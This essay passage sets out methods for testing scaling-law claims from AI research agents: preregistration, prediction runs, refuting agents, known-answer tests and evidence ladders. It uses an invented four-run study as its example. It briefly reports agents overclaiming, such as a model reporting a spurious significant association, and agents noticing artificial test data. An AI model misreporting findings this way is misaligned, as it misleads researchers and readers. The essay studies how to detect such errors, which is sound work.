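| Plot the local exponents | An exponent that drifts or never settles | A curve that nearly coincides with a power law |
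| Fit rival curves, including a straight line | A different curve that fits as well or better | A rival that nobody tried |
| Predict the largest sizes, then run them | A ceiling, or a formula that only suits the fitted data | A confounder that keeps growing with size |
| Repeat with another measure and another implementation | A bug, or a quirk of one measure | A mistake that both versions share |

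No single test can replace the others. A successful prediction is strong evidence about the shape of a curve but doesn't show what causes it. If every agent gets 100,000 tokens and output depends only on total tokens, a curve fitted to small teams will predict the output of large ones, even though adding agents has no effect beyond adding tokens.

The invented paper fails at the first step because its author recorded no plan. Its team sizes cover a factor of eight, with only one seed each, and a reviewer could reject the word "law" for that reason alone. It also doesn't report whether larger teams had more tokens in total. The local exponents vary widely, a straight line with an offset fits slightly better than the power law, and nobody tested a prediction or repeated the study.

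### Registering the analysis

Preregistration means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for studies whose subjects are AI agents. Researchers who use it specify the exact model version, the full prompts, the limits on tokens and retries, and the rule for discarding malformed answers. They also report how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests.

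For the invented study, the plan would list the sizes and seeds, define output as tasks completed in a fixed simulated time, and specify how to treat runs that crash. The author would also commit to calling growth super-linear only if the whole 95% interval for the exponent lay above 1.

Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it, to show how much these choices can matter. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. The last step in the table is therefore useful only if the author names the alternative measures and implementations in advance and reports all of them.

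Horton and colleagues, economists whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in registration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense no longer limits the search. I think Vaccaro is right about the danger, but the low cost also makes a plan easy to fake, since a researcher can run everything first and then register the winning version. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises this problem for studies that use a language model to analyse data, because researchers can always try again with a released model. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet.

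In a simulation study, researchers can register their plan and then take the seeds from a public random number published later, such as a lottery draw. Earlier exploration does no harm, because those seeds produce new runs that nobody could have seen when the plan was registered.

Software can also enforce part of a plan. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, describes a system that fixes the statistical test before the language model writes any code. A separate component removes the validation data from the part of the computer where that code runs, although the released version doesn't yet use this component automatically. The system also makes each test draw on an error budget. The threshold that the p-value of test number t has to meet is

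α_t = γ_t·W₀ + (α − W₀)·Σ γ_{t−τ}

where α is the target share of false discoveries, W₀ is the starting budget, and the γ values are weights that shrink over time and add up to at most 1. The sum runs over the times τ of earlier discoveries, so each discovery pays for further tests. In one illustration with α at 0.05 and W₀ at 0.005, the first test has a threshold of 0.00027. A discovery there raises the next threshold to 0.00247, which a p-value of 0.048 still fails to meet.

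In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of the discoveries were false when every test used a threshold of 0.05. The error budget reduced this to about 1%, well under the 5% target, so it probably missed real effects that a looser rule would have found. It would be extremely strict for a four-run study, where the invented exponent would have to be about 7 to meet a threshold of 0.00027.

### Testing a prediction

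Suppose the author runs five seeds at each of eight sizes, doubling from 10 to 1,280 agents, and the curve and scatter match those of the original four runs. The 95% interval for the exponent would then be 1.09 to 1.15, which excludes linear growth. The author would next have to choose a larger size to predict.

At 5,120 agents, the curve predicts about 10,900 tasks. The 95% range for the average of five new runs (taken on a logarithmic scale) is 9,100 to 13,100. But if output per agent stopped rising at 1,280 agents, the average would be about 9,200, which is also inside that range. An average inside the range would therefore not show that super-linear growth continues.

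At 10,240 agents, the power law predicts about 23,800 tasks, with a range of 19,500 to 29,000. Growth that turned linear at 1,280 agents would give 18,400, so a result near 23,800 would count against linear growth. It would not rule out a curve in which output per agent rises with the logarithm of team size, because that curve predicts only about 9% less than the power law. The author should calculate what each plausible rival predicts before paying for the runs, because runs that can't distinguish the power law from any of them would waste money.

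The author also has to publish the prediction with a range that includes every important source of error. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) rightly fits its laws to training runs below a compute threshold and tests them on larger runs. It calculates intervals for the prediction error by resampling the larger runs while keeping the fitted laws fixed. As the paper explains, these intervals leave out variation between training seeds and uncertainty in the fit.

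### Asking an agent to break the claim

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that AI agents have made it nearly as easy to try to refute an analysis as to run one. They want authors to submit a runnable package with each paper, and reviewers to use an agent that tries to refute the main claim. For the invented paper, such an agent could add seeds, equalise the token budgets and fit the rival curves within a day or so.

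An agent told to break a claim is as free to choose its analysis as one told to support it. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and asked one to show that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to show no link. The first found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second reported an estimate close to zero.

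These results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. The second agent gave its estimate per single nanomole. Converted to the same units as the first agent's estimate, its interval runs from a fall of 0.050 points to a rise of 0.060, which includes that estimate. The second agent had found a less precise analysis, which is not evidence against the link. An agent could "refute" a scaling law in the same way by dropping half the runs so that the interval included 1. A reviewer's agent should therefore follow a list of checks fixed in advance and be required to report intervals rather than verdicts.

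### The known-answer test

The steps so far check one study at a time, while a known-answer test checks the research agent that produces the studies. A tester gives the whole automated pipeline simulated data whose exponent is exactly 1 and counts how often the pipeline falsely reports super-linear scaling.

Nobody seems to have run this test for scaling claims. The closest example is by Gunsilius and colleagues, who counted how often agents reported significant effects in datasets that contained none. *Fisher-R1* (2026) also tests agents against verified answers, and introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks on real scientific data. Its opening example is close to a scaling study. GPT-5.4 detected a few extreme points in a dataset but still fitted a straight line, and reported a highly significant association that those points had produced. A rank-based test found no significant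 association. However, an agent that receives a finished dataset can't choose which sizes to simulate or rerun simulations with disappointing results, so a test for scaling claims must also include those stages.

For the invented example, I would specify the test as follows.

| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
| True relation | y = x·e^ε for each of five measures of output, so that every exponent is exactly 1 |
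| Noise | ε follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.15 at every size, with a correlation of 0.5 between measures from the same run |
| Sizes | The agent chooses any team sizes from 10 to 1,280 |
| Budget | 13,000 simulated agents per attempt, enough for five runs at each of eight sizes |
| Repetitions | 100 complete attempts, from the research question to the finished paper, each with new random data |
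| False announcement | The title, abstract or conclusion states that any measure grows super-linearly or that output per agent rises with team size |
| Decision rule | The pipeline fails if six or more of the 100 papers contain a false announcement |

A pipeline that uses one measure chosen in advance, and claims a result only when the whole 95% interval lies above 1, would make a false claim 2.5% of the time. It would fail this test by chance about 4% of the time, whereas a pipeline with a false-claim rate of 10% would fail 94% of the time.

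The count can also hint at what went wrong. For an agent that always ran four single simulations, as in the invented paper, I calculate these expected numbers of false announcements:

| Habit of the agent | Expected in 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Requires the correct 95% interval to lie above 1 | 2.5 |
| Uses 1.96 standard errors instead of 4.30 | 9 |
| Treats one standard error as the whole uncertainty | 21 |
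| Uses the correct interval but runs ten independent studies and reports the best | 22 |
| Announces super-linear scaling whenever the exponent is above 1 | 50 |

An agent that never announced anything would pass, so the test needs a second set of 100 attempts in which every exponent is 1.12. With the full budget, a good design would detect this almost every time. A third set could test for confounding by making output depend only on total tokens. The correct conclusion would then be that adding agents doesn't help if the total budget stays the same.

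The agents must also treat the data as real. In early trials by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the data, and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. The researchers corrected such details in every copy and gave each agent access only to its own folder. They also used real datasets with shuffled treatments, in case artificial data provoked unusual behaviour. A scaling test could similarly run the actual simulation with communication switched off and a separate supply of tasks for each agent. Total output would then be proportional to team size on average, with realistic noise.

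Comparing a finding with random noise is a useful test only if the noise is realistic. *When AI Does Science* (2025) audited KOSMOS, an AI system that does scientific research, by comparing its findings in radiation biology with results from random sets of genes. It judged one finding well supported, one plausible but unproven, and one false. The comparison treated genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same biological pathway tend to vary together. If the random sets are simpler than the real ones, a finding can look more unusual than it is.

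A pass shows that the pipeline rarely reports super-linear growth where there is none, under the test's conditions. It doesn't show that any particular paper is correct, and the developers would have to repeat the test whenever they changed the model or the prompts.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Hongmin Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes a ladder of seven levels for deciding what an abstract may claim, each with its own wording and required evidence. At L0, the lowest, an author may say only that an AI system proposed a possibility. L1 covers claims supported by a model or simulation, with baselines and other checks. L3 requires independent data or an independent laboratory. L5 covers a regularity that holds across several settings within stated limits, and L6 is for results that are ready to use.

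The invented study has no baseline, so it belongs at L0, while the word "law" implies L5. Hongmin Li calls such a gap "epistemic debt". The author can close the gap by adding evidence or changing the claim. The claim could be made weaker ("somewhat faster" instead of "super-linear"), narrower ("teams of 10 to 80 agents in this simulation" instead of "teams of agents") or more tentative ("suggests" instead of "shows"). The rule also covers what a title or figure implies, so the title "A Scaling Law for AI Teams" is still an overclaim even if the paper qualifies it later.

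Hongmin Li also asks authors to pair each claim with a stronger one that the evidence does not support. The table does this for three outcomes, the last two hypothetical, and assumes 100,000 tokens per agent.

| Outcome | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| The original four runs | "In four single runs with 10 to 80 agents, the fitted exponent was 1.12 (95% interval 0.70 to 1.54), which is compatible with sub-linear, linear or super-linear growth." | Larger teams are more productive per agent. |
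| Forty runs that exclude β = 1 | "In this simulation, with 100,000 tokens per agent, output grew faster than team size between 10 and 1,280 agents (exponent 1.12, 95% interval 1.09 to 1.15)." | Adding agents raises output when the total number of tokens stays the same, or the trend continues above 1,280 agents. |
| A successful prediction at 10,240 agents | "A power law fitted to teams of up to 1,280 agents predicted the average output of five teams of 10,240 to within its stated range." | The relation is exactly a power law, or it holds for other simulations, tasks and language models. |

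None of the three supported claims amounts to claiming a scaling law, since "power law" in the third only names the fitted curve. To claim one, researchers would need to find the same pattern in several different simulations, and preferably have a theory that explains it.

The ladder is too coarse to replace the numbers, since forty runs and four hundred could both count as L1. The sentence stating a claim therefore has to include the interval and the range of sizes. Hongmin Li describes the ladder as a template and leaves each field to decide what evidence a level requires.

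Nobody appears to have tested whether the scheme works. In the paper's simulation, overclaiming disappears under "perfect calibration", but only because that setting rules out claims above the permitted level. Hongmin Li chose the other settings by hand and states that the simulation illustrates the framework without validating it. A proper test would give reviewers the same papers with and without the ladder, then check whether they agreed on the levels and whether the revised abstracts overclaimed less.

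### What each check costs

A reader with only the paper can count the runs, divide the largest size by the smallest, and compare the wording with the interval. If the paper prints its results, the reader can also shuffle them. In the invented data, the tasks per agent were 0.95, 1.26, 1.03 and 1.35. If growth were linear and the relative noise were the same at every size, these four figures would be equally likely to appear in any order. Of the 24 possible orders, five give an exponent of 1.12 or higher, so linear growth would produce a result like this about a fifth of the time.

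*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the papers substantially under-report the details needed to replicate their conclusions. The survey offers a checklist but warns that no known set of steps guarantees a good fit.

With the code and logs, a reviewer can look for discarded runs, see what the seeds varied, and add up the tokens each team used. The reviewer can also check the dates to see whether the author registered the plan before the first recorded run. Publishing only the final code isn't enough because, as Vaccaro points out, it lets others repeat the reported analysis without revealing the ones the author tried and abandoned.

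Other questions need new runs. The table assumes 100,000 tokens per agent, except where the total is fixed, and a price of $1 per million tokens.

| New runs | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five each with 10 and 80 agents, sharing 1 million tokens per run | Does team size matter at an equal budget? | $10 |
| Five each with 10 and 80 agents, at 100,000 tokens per agent | Does the original difference appear with new seeds? | $45 |
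| Five each at eight sizes from 10 to 1,280 | Is growth super-linear over a wide range, and does the curve bend? | $1,275 |
| Five with 10,240 agents | Does the curve predict larger teams? | $5,120 |

The first two checks cost $55 together and could show whether the others are worth running. If 80 agents do no better than 10 on the same total budget, that would seriously weaken the explanation that large teams work more productively, however straight the line is. The second check would narrow the interval for the exponent to about ±0.11, although two sizes aren't enough to show whether the trend bends.

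The simulations in a known-answer test need hardly any computing, because a formula generates the data, but the agent still has to plan and write at least 100 papers. That much work is reasonable for a company that sells a research agent, but far too much for someone reviewing one manuscript.

### Early findings

Strict tests could suppress useful discoveries. If the true exponent were 1.12, a study with four single runs and the same scatter would exclude linear growth only about 12% of the time, so a journal that required this would reject most such studies even though the effect was real. It would also distort the published record, because the studies that passed would tend to have overestimated the exponent or underestimated the noise.

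This is a good argument against using the tests to decide what people may publish, but it doesn't justify calling four runs a law. An early finding is useful because it helps other researchers decide where to look, and an exponent reported with its interval does that well. Vaccaro makes a similar point about unplanned discoveries, which authors can still report if they label them as exploratory. A surprising result that later passes a registered test is more convincing than one that its author claims to have predicted all along.

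Fa and Culjak would go further and treat an agent's results in the empirical sciences as hypotheses, not publishable conclusions, until an experiment confirms them. That may be sensible in medicine, where an agent can reanalyse old data indefinitely without learning anything new about patients. It would be too strict for a claim about a simulation, because each new run is an experiment on the system the claim describes. The rule becomes appropriate when the author makes claims about real teams of agents.

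Reviewers may prefer papers that claim a scaling law, so an author who calls four simulations "exploratory" could lose out to one who ran the same four and announced a discovery. Registration alone won't change that. Conferences could help by accepting small studies that state their uncertainty, and by asking for new runs only when the abstract makes a claim that needs them.
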